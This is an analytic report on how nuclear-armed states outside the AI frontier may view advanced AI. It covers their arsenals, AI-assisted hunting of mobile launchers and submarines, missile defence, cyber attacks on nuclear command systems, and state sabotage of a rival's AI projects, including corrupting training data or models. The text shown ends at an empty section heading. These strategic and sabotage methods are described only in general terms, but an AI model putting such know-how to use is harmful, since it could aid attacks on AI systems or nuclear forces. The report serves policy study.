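# How nuclear-armed states outside the AI frontier view advanced AI

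## The seven states, their arsenals and the question asked of them

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Two of them, the United States and China, also build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The other seven keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. Advanced AI could weaken that threat if it helped an opponent find the weapons, stop them in flight or disrupt the orders to fire them. A state with a small arsenal and no leading AI industry would therefore seem to have good reason for alarm. It is harder to establish whether the seven governments are alarmed, because most of them disclose little about their nuclear forces and even less about AI's role in them.

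### Who is at the AI frontier

The AI frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines models' test results into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

Those averages use data that end in December 2025. The field has moved a good deal since then, but the order of countries has not changed. *Inside the AI Index*, a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, had since January lagged the best closed ones by about four months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. At the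 end of 2026 the leading public models still came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Model counts give a rougher picture of which other countries are in the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France and Britain. It lists none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. This suggests that those five produced no notable models but doesn't prove it, because the chart covers only selected places and uses a hand-picked list of models. Data centres are distributed even more unevenly, with 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

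France has real AI capacity, but below the frontier. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored 135 on the Epoch AI index, with a wide margin of error (125 to 136). A revised R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 142 that same month, and OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 147. The 12-point gap between Mistral Medium 3 and o3 is substantial, since Epoch AI likens a gap of eight points to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5.

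Britain stands outside the frontier, though the case is weaker than for the other six states. London is home to Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, and Epoch AI credits those models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154 at the end of 2025, above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152. Judged by where the researchers work, Britain would be at the frontier. But the laboratory belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI lists its work under Google. Ownership seems the better guide for deterrence, because what matters is whether a government can count on using a model in its own forces. A British government would have to negotiate for Gemini with a firm subject to American law.

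### The arsenals

The table's estimates are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The warhead figures exclude retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, though some versions have exceptions. According to NE Herald's *Big nuclear shift*, India's pledge allows it to respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere.

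| State | Warheads | Delivery systems | First-use policy | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 intercontinental missiles, 13 missile submarines, about 60 bombers, many shorter-range weapons | Doctrine allows first use | United States and NATO |
| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines, about 50 aircraft with cruise missiles | No pledge against first use | Russia |
| Britain | 225 | 4 missile submarines | No pledge against first use | Russia |
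| India | 190 | 48 aircraft, 88 land-based missile launchers, 3 missile submarines | No first use | Pakistan and China |
| Pakistan | 170 | 36 aircraft, 126 land-based missile launchers; a sea-launched missile in testing | Rejects no first use | India |
| Israel | 90 | About 50 aircraft, 50 land-based missiles, perhaps 20 cruise missiles on submarines | None declared | Iran |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles of short to intercontinental range | No pledge against first use | United States and South Korea |

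Later estimates agree with these. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), published in May, again estimated that Russia had about 4,400 warheads. In September, The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that the Federation of American Scientists, a US non-profit, put India's total at about 190. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because nearly all of these numbers come from one small team, the federation's nuclear project, which Kristensen and Korda run.

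Analysts can reach very different warhead counts for the same country, and much depends on their method. Kristensen and Korda think North Korea has enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60. Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports a South Korean analyst's estimate of 130 to 150. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues calculated that Pakistan could theoretically make between 308 and 569 warheads if it used all its weapon-grade material. They estimate that it has 170, partly because it lacks launchers for several hundred and probably holds some material in reserve.

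The arsenals differ in readiness as well as in size. Russia has about 1,796 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, France 280 and Britain 120. India may have begun sending about a dozen to sea on one submarine. By the same estimates, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea keep all their warheads in storage.

### Why a small arsenal has to hide

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of one's own. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. If such a strike destroyed 95% of Russia's deployed warheads, about 90 would survive. The same success rate against Pakistan's entire stock would leave eight or nine, and missile defences might stop some of those. At 99%, Russia would still have 18 and Pakistan one or two. States with small arsenals therefore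 have to keep attackers from locating their weapons, because too few would survive an accurate attack.

The sum is crude because warheads are kept together in submarines and depots, so an attack would destroy or miss many at once. Britain is the clearest example. At any time, one of its four submarines is on patrol with about 40 warheads, and the others are in port, in preparation or in overhaul. An enemy that found and sank that submarine and destroyed the rest in harbour would eliminate the whole deterrent. The fleet also has little spare capacity. Kristensen and Korda report that maintenance delays have helped lengthen British patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years. India commissioned its third missile submarine in April 2026. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls three boats a crucial threshold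 for round-the-clock operation, since a navy needs spare vessels to cover repairs and transit.

States can also hide weapons on land by moving launchers, tunnelling, or scattering the parts. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of Pakistan's National Defence Complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts, each at a different site, and would assemble it only at the last moment. This protects against a single strike but slows retaliation. In a 2023 speech that Kristensen and colleagues quote, Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said that with missiles able to reach all of India "there is no place for India's strategic weapons to hide". But a missile that can reach every point in a country still needs the right coordinates, and AI might help find them.

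Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first. Well-hidden forces support it, because an attacker who cannot destroy them gains nothing by striking first. Kristensen and Korda describe how missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads weaken it. One such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pressed to fire their own before they lose them.

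Surviving weapons are also useless unless somebody can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. In Pakistan, the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, makes the decision, and its Strategic Plans Division carries it out through the command network. According to Kristensen and Korda, AI already contributes to many states' NC3. They assume that it mainly plays a supporting role, such as predicting when equipment will need repair or running training simulators, and has no part in launch authority or targeting. This is an assumption about systems that every nuclear-armed state keeps highly secret.

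### The four-part test

The seven governments publish such different amounts, in such different forms, that a fair comparison needs the same questions for each:

1. Does the government, or someone close to it, name AI?
2. Does the speaker tie AI to the survival of nuclear weapons, their ability to penetrate defences, or their command?
3. Does the speaker describe the state's own lag in AI (its AI gap) as the danger?
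4. Has the state changed its forces or spending for that reason?

A state can easily meet the first condition and none of the others. Saalman found in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) that most of India's official releases on military AI concern uncrewed systems for purposes such as stopping border incursions and fighting conventional wars, not nuclear weapons. When a government warns that AI could cause false alarms or rush leaders into a decision, it is talking about nuclear command, but it is not necessarily admitting weakness. The warning is about the technology, and a state at the frontier could give the same one. Only the question about the state's own lag distinguishes such a warning from an admission of weakness.

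Changes in forces are hard to interpret because all nine states are modernising anyway. Kristensen and Korda list the usual motives: ageing weapons, the wish for new capabilities, media hype, corporate lobbying, the lack of arms control treaties and, perhaps above all, the wish to keep a second strike secure as opponents improve. A new missile therefore doesn't show that a state is responding to AI. France's M51 submarine missile is a clear example of a response to another technology, missile defence. Analysts think each new version flies farther and penetrates better to offset improvements in opponents' defences. The equivalent for AI would be a programme that officials justify, in a speech or a budget document, as a response to a rival's progress in AI.

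### Whose word counts, and what silence is worth

Official doctrine and statements rank highest as evidence of a government's position. State-linked experts (retired officers, advisers and institutes close to a government) rank second because their views are informed but not official policy. Outside analysts rank last because they tend to infer what a state fears from what it ought to fear, though they may well understand the technology better than any of the officials.

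In Pakistan, a retired general proved a better guide to nuclear policy than a sitting president. In 2008 an interviewer asked President Asif Ali Zardari whether the country would adopt no first use. He answered that he was against nuclear warfare altogether, which listeners took as a yes, and the military pushed back. In May 2024 Kidwai, the retired general, twice said flatly that Pakistan has no such policy. Kristensen and colleagues explain that Pakistan does not regularly publish its doctrine, and that such details usually come from retired officials speaking in a personal capacity.

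One state's claims about another's nuclear thinking deserve more suspicion. Kristensen and colleagues discount Indian officials' remarks about Pakistan's arsenal as often politically motivated. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* quotes a US intelligence assessment that Kim Jong-un sees nuclear weapons as a "guarantor of regime security". The assessment may be accurate, but it is Washington's account of Kim's view rather than his own.

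Often there is nothing to rank. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that most nuclear-armed states provide essentially no information about the size of their stockpiles. Britain stopped publishing its operational figures in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, India's government never officially announced the commissioning of its third missile submarine, though the defence minister posted one line in Hindi on social media that day. A government this secretive about its submarines is unlikely to say publicly that AI could find them.

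Silence is evidence of calm only to the extent that a worried government would have spoken. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government is equally likely to be worried or unworried, and an unworried one always keeps quiet. If a worried government would also keep quiet nine times in ten, silence lowers the chance that it is worried only from 50% to 47%. If it would keep quiet three times in ten, silence lowers the chance to 23%. Israel is surely close to the first case. An omission is stronger evidence of calm in Russia, which publishes its nuclear doctrine, or in Britain, which publishes long defence reviews.

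Because official records are thin, Saalman turns to technical, media and industry reports about equipment. These reports are useful for learning what armed forces do with AI, but much less so for learning what governments fear from it.

### Behind whom?

A nuclear force has to survive attack by a particular opponent, so the AI that matters to it is that opponent's. Pakistan plans against India, which is itself outside the frontier. A Pakistani planner may worry about Indian AI even though both countries are far behind the United States. India faces both Pakistan and China, which is one of the two leaders in AI. The main opponent of Russia and North Korea is the United States, so their lag behind the leader is also a lag behind their opponent.

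France and Britain trail the United States in AI, but it is their ally. Britain draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so an American lead in AI gives it more reason to worry about dependence than about attack. If Britain or France feared a disarming strike, the threat would have to come from Russia, which is not at the AI frontier. None of Israel's regional opponents is at the frontier either.

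A lag behind the leaders can also matter less than it sounds. India and Pakistan can download the same open-weight model on the same day and, if they have the computers to run it, both be a few months behind the best. Satellite images, radar data and trained crews are not freely available like this, and may well be what gives one country a lead over its neighbour.

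## How a lead in AI could weaken another state's nuclear deterrent

A state with a lead in AI could threaten another state's missiles only by turning that lead into sensors, weapons or software that can reach them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed three ways to prevent a second strike. On Lalwani's list, an attacker could destroy the arsenal before it can fire, disable the nuclear command, control and communications systems that would carry the order, or shoot down whatever is launched. AI could help with each. It could also do harm less directly, by leaving leaders less time to decide or by making new weapons quicker and cheaper to develop.

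Almost all the analysts who have studied how a lead in AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent live in the United States, and they mostly consider a contest among the United States, China and Russia. Pimpale makes the most detailed case for alarm in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, but largely leaves out the six smaller nuclear powers for lack of space, saying only that the tactics against them would be much the same. These analyses are not evidence of what anyone in Moscow, Islamabad or Pyongyang believes.

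### Finding mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile and survives by moving. Attackers look for it in satellite images and intercepted signals, but they collect far more of both than people can review. Sorting through this material seems to be the task AI is best suited to. Austin Long, a former strategist on the US Joint Staff, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that machine learning already helps with much of the first sorting of American satellite images, which underlie much American targeting. Developers can train models on photographs of launchers from military parades. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) had already described the United States, China and Russia as using the search for mobile missiles to learn how to build AI into targeting generally.

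Even a good model needs recent satellite images, which have become cheap. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare a French SPOT satellite of the late 1980s with Planet's SkySats. The SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of ten metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. Together, 21 SkySats make about six passes a day over a given target, and Planet plans to increase this to as many as 30 passes a day.

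A missile truck that drives at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 200 kilometres of where a satellite saw it four hours ago, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. If the satellite saw it 48 minutes ago, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink both figures, and AI might shrink them further by predicting where crews tend to hide. The size of the area matters because, in most published models, the attacker bombards all of it with nuclear warheads, of which it has a limited number.

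A mobile missile crew can make its launcher harder to find by moving in short bursts, at night or under cloud, and parking beneath netting or in a tunnel. The state can also build decoy trucks. Radar satellites see through darkness and cloud, but not through every kind of cover. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies assumed badly run launcher forces and so underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track, and that simple changes in operation keep the missiles survivable today.

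Measures that make mobile launchers harder to track do not protect launchers that are still in garrison. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attack would not require tracking. The weakness is worse for states that store warheads separately from missiles, as Kristensen and Korda believe Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do. An attacker who knew which depots held the warheads could strike those depots without having to find the launchers.

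### Finding submarines

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so searchers have to listen for low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with noise. AI might combine many weak clues: sonar readings, the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and the surface wake, which radar satellites may be able to detect. Pimpale adds lidar satellites, which send down pulses of light and, at some frequencies, could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it afterwards.

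Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, doubts that any algorithm can detect submarines reliably enough. A detector sensitive enough to catch a faint signal also raises false alarms, and better software cannot remove that trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million square kilometres of ocean are divided into 100,000 squares, one of which contains a submarine. A detector that recognises the submarine 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the empty squares would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Checking again would rule out most of these, but the submarine keeps moving in the meantime, and its navy can cause more false alarms by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

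According to Stefanick, the ranges at which submarines can hear each other seem to be shrinking despite better processing, and nuclear-powered boats occasionally collide because neither crew detected the other. Sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. He therefore expects sensors to protect missile submarines more than expose them, and judges the boats reliable for 20 years and beyond. Winter-Levy is also optimistic, but he relies on Stefanick's paper, so his agreement adds little independent support.

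Stefanick's forecast covers the American, Russian and Chinese fleets. American boats have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in, while Russian and Chinese boats stay near home, protected by aircraft, mines and attack submarines. A small navy with a single boat on patrol may have less room to hide and fewer forces to protect it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. An opponent could track a newer navy's noisy boats today even without AI. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if an opponent's AI reliably located missile submarines, it could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A state that relies on one boat to survive a first strike would have few other means of retaliating.

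### Precise conventional strike

An attacker who can destroy nuclear forces with conventional weapons avoids the political backlash of using nuclear weapons first. Two campaigns in 2025 made this look more practical. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel combined intelligence, covert action and conventional forces to sharply reduce Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and discusses this alongside Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. It concludes that mobile nuclear forces now have to withstand a rapidly changing threat.

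AI could improve weapons' guidance and coordinate many weapons at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts and nuclear weapons especially quickly. Pimpale focuses more on accuracy. A very small nuclear warhead can destroy a silo with little or no fallout if the missile lands within a few metres of it, so he thinks a disarming strike with that accuracy might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might then be more willing to consider such a strike, even though it would be no easier to carry out.

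The campaigns of 2025 are limited evidence that an attacker could disarm a nuclear-armed state. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the Russian bombers were parked on airfields. Both attackers also gained a great deal from partial success, which is enough in a conventional war. But an attacker who destroys most of a state's nuclear missiles could still be hit by the rest.

### Missile defence

Missile defence is meant to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles, with a 96% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one of the 11 got through would still be more than a third, and decoys would raise it.

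AI could improve missile defence by predicting trajectories faster, telling warheads from decoys and perhaps helping to design lighter interceptors. But a model needs data from the opponent's missile tests to tell warheads from decoys, and the opponent has good reason to hide or falsify that data. Cost has been at least as large an obstacle. Winter-Levy cites a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit are especially wasteful because the defender must spread them around the planet without knowing where a launch will come from. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

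Pimpale believes AI could cut costs enough for the United States or China to afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. But even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate state might smuggle a weapon into the enemy's territory in advance.

### Attacks on command and shorter decisions

Winter-Levy calls cyber attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) the most plausible route to weakening a deterrent, and the hardest to assess. AI has become good at finding flaws in software. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nobody can hack the weapons directly, since they are not on a network, but that the systems that transmit launch orders may be exposed. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to break into early-warning systems outright and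 more likely to confuse or delay them. A delay could greatly help the attacker by giving it time to hunt down launchers that survived the first strike.

An attacker could not safely test malicious code on another state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a very secret system. The code would also have to stay inside the real network undetected, perhaps for years. American NC3 has more than 150 separate systems, some of which use different software and frequencies. Some states bury command bunkers 700 metres down, where even a direct nuclear hit may not destroy them. British submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister for use if the government has ceased to exist, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic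 system, Perimeter, to enable launch if its leaders were dead.

A smaller nuclear-armed state probably has fewer backup communication channels than the United States. But its equipment may also be older and contain less software, which makes it harder to attack remotely. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these differences matters more.

Shorter decision times can make war more likely without disarming anyone. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply, while a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten. Such a missile doesn't need AI, but AI may change how states react to it. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that all nuclear powers would move closer to hair-trigger alert, for fear of losing their weapons, and would take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. At a Federation of American Scientists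 meeting in February 2026, one panellist defended slowness because delay gives diplomats time to calm a crisis.

A weak state might even want less human control over its nuclear weapons. Long suggests that a leader who trusts neither generals nor successors could be attracted to an AI that would imitate the leader's nuclear decisions after the leader's death. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats may have been more credible because people had less power to call them off. If that is right, reducing human control would be the cheapest way for a weak state to strengthen a doubtful deterrent, but also one of the most dangerous.

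### Faster weapons research

All these routes would become easier if AI made military hardware cheap. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making it by a factor of ten. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender can outbuild the attacker.

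Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving than the tenfold one he suggests. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research takes 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales about 21%, and production 31% to 51%. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale replies that much of this is office work too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost a few thousand, because the price also covers testing and design. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to costs. These are fair points, but they make the tenfold saving a guess about how factories will change, and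 he offers it without assuming any progress in robotics.

Research also has to wait for experiments. Pimpale concedes that beyond some point a cleverer AI would stop speeding up a programme, because people could not build and test things fast enough. Long thinks this limit favours the old nuclear powers in warhead design, because AI needs data on how warheads perform. The United States has the most data from past tests, and Russia, Britain and France are also likely to benefit. He expects AI to do little for states without such records. Three of the seven states covered here could therefore gain from using AI in warhead design without being at the frontier.

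### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a state has 60 mobile launchers with one missile each. An attacker has a 0.5 chance of locating each launcher and a 0.9 chance of destroying each one it locates, so 33 survive on average. If AI and better sensors raise the chance of location to 0.95, each launcher has a 0.855 chance of being destroyed, and 8.7 survive on average. A missile defence that stops half of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers would then let about four through.

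| Chance of locating a launcher | Chance of destroying it once located | Missile defence | Missiles that arrive, on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | None | 33 | Practically zero |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | None | 8.7 | About 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | Stops half | 4.4 | About 1 in 90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | None | 1.2 | About 3 in 10 |

Without a missile defence, the attacker must succeed in all 60 attempts to escape retaliation. With a 0.855 chance of success each time, the chance of this is 0.855 to the 60th power, or about 1 in 12,000. In this example, AI cuts the expected retaliation by almost three-quarters, but an attempt at a complete disarming strike would still almost certainly fail.

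A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what such odds mean for a leader who weighs an attack. Let *p* be the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. The attack is worth making only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*.

If we leave out *I* for simplicity, a 1 in 12,000 chance of success would require a prize worth about 12,000 times the damage of retaliation, while even odds would require one worth only as much as the damage.

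The long odds depend on each launcher's fate being independent of the others', which may not be true of real forces. An attack on command links could prevent all 60 from firing. If a cyber attack had a one in ten chance of blocking the launch order for as long as the attacker needed, the chance of no retaliation would be at least 10%, more than a thousand times higher than before. Missiles on the same submarine are also lost together. Suppose the 60 missiles were split equally among four submarines, and the attacker had the same 0.855 chance of finding and sinking each one. An average of 8.7 missiles would still survive, but the chance that none survived would rise to 53%, because the attacker would have to succeed only four times. If only one submarine were at sea and the others were destroyed in harbour, the attacker would have to find and sink just that one.

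Shared failures can also save the defender. If one kind of netting fools the attacker's software once, it may do so 30 times, and an attacking commander who expected nine survivors would face several times as many. The attacker can't easily predict which kind of shared failure will occur.

### Would a large lead end deterrence?

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do to defeat a nuclear deterrent: prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept what survives, and overcome the moral taboo on nuclear use. He argues that deterrence has held because doing all of this together was too expensive, though never physically impossible. A state with a large enough lead in AI could attempt several of these projects at once. He thinks only the United States and China could try, and estimates that it would take two to five years once the lead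 was large enough.

Goldstein and Salib consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If one state's AGI could disable every rival arsenal, that state would in effect be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory. They are less certain than Pimpale that AGI will be able to do this. Nuclear bombs are 1940s technology, submarines are small objects in a vast ocean, and physics limits how far engine noise carries through rough water. If rival arsenals remain usable, a state with AGI could still win wars over third countries, where a nuclear threat isn't credible, but it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state.

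Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would have to find and destroy every kind of weapon within the same few minutes, without a rehearsal, against an enemy trying to deceive it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were, and would risk the country's survival on that claim. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet cannot force it to concede on matters it cares about.

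Much of the disagreement is about how many surviving missiles an attacker could tolerate. On the classic academic view, it makes little difference whether an attacker destroys 50% or 90% of a large arsenal, because what remains would be devastating either way. American policy has long taken another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The right-hand column of the table above is the relevant measure for the first view, while the second is concerned with the average number of missiles that arrive. AI changes the average much sooner than it changes that column, so it could make a state at the frontier bolder in a crisis well before that state could disarm anyone. Winter-Levy accepts that such a state's threats to escalate might become more credible.

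The optimistic argument is also much stronger for states with large and varied arsenals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an American AI lead would probably not be enough against China, which could respond with its own AI industry. Russia's arsenal would be hard to destroy, but its economy might wither until the state collapsed, as the Soviet Union did. The small nuclear powers would be far easier to disarm or coerce. This is one forum writer's opinion, with little calculation behind it, but the ordering seems right, because an attacker needs fewer successes against a state with few warheads, submarines and command links.

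### Could a lagging state adapt in time?

Netting, decoy trucks, tunnels and faster launchers make nuclear weapons harder to find and require no advanced technology. Winter-Levy stresses that states far from the AI frontier can use them, and Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Other countermeasures are slower. A new class of missile submarine takes many years to build, so a state that relied on one boat at sea could hardly add a second within Pimpale's two-to-five-year timeframe.

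A state must also notice a threat before it can adapt to it. It can see an attacker's satellites and interceptors, and a large defence system would take years to deploy. But if software suddenly got much better at reading pictures the attacker had already collected, the target would see no change. Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous periods could begin this way, especially if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. He and Lalwani admit that such a fast takeoff could change their conclusion, but they expect armed forces to adopt new systems more slowly than laboratories produce them, which would give the other side some time.

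AI might also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, who argues that AI may improve deception more than detection and so allow deterrence to hold. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman gives the example of underwater drones that adjust their signatures to pass for missile submarines. Building such decoys would require some skill in AI, though perhaps not the best models. Rehman expects leads in the contest between deception and detection to be brief and hard to judge. Uncertainty might discourage a first strike, since the attacker could not trust its information about the target, but it could also drive both sides to build more weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly points out that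 nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

Many of the ways a state could protect its deterrent make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. These include dispersing launchers, letting junior commanders fire without orders, and building a "dead hand" that launches automatically. The risk would increase most for states that now keep their warheads in storage. Storage prevents accidents and theft, but a state that feared a sudden disarming strike would want its warheads mounted on missiles.

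Diplomacy is another option, but Pimpale sees little hope in it because the leading state has no reason to sign a treaty that benefits only the laggard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that controls built into AI hardware might let a leading state assure other states that its AI work will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. The leading state would still have to be willing to give that assurance.

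### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A lagging state could instead sabotage the leader's AI projects to stop the lead from growing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of such sabotage already restrains the leading powers, because any state that sought dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would have to expect its rivals to disable the project first. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

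"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. They start with spying and covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model itself. Next come open cyber attacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper considers the attacker's task fairly easy. By its account, a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying them would add years of construction and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

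The paper mostly discusses superpowers, but it also claims that *any* rival who finds a project unacceptable can have it disabled. This is plausible for the lower steps, spying and covert sabotage, which require good hackers or a well-placed employee. A state can have both without an AI industry. But stopping a lead this way is much harder than slowing it, because several companies in two countries are near the frontier and a company whose training run fails can start again. A saboteur who set back the American companies might only give China the lead. The saboteur would also have to act at the right time. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only early, before the rival has trained the decisive systems, while Rehman doubts that anyone will recognise that moment. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by catching its radioactive dust in paper filters, but a data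 centre gives off no such trace.

Fewer states could credibly threaten more severe actions, such as bombing an American data centre. Russia and North Korea have missiles that can reach the United States. Britain and France are American allies, and Pakistan built its missiles to reach India. A state that bombed an American data centre would depend on its nuclear arsenal to deter retaliation, even though it attacked because it feared losing that arsenal. Its threat to attack is most credible while the arsenal is still safe, which is also when it has the least reason to attack.

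Sabotaging AI development may not work against a regional rival. If India's armed forces ran a downloaded open-weight model, Pakistan could not stop them by attacking a training run, because the model would have been trained in another country and copies would be widely available. Pakistan would have to attack the satellites, data links and computers that India used with the model to find Pakistani launchers, and that attack could start the war that Pakistan's arsenal is meant to prevent.

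## Pakistan's concern about Indian military AI

Pakistani officials have warned about military AI many times since the spring of 2025, mostly at the United Nations and often using India as their example. Scholars at institutes close to the armed forces go further, writing that Indian AI could expose Pakistan's nuclear missiles and that Pakistan is falling behind, which officials have not said explicitly. Both groups have used the fighting of May 2025 to support their arguments, although there is little reliable evidence of what AI contributed to it.

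### What officials say

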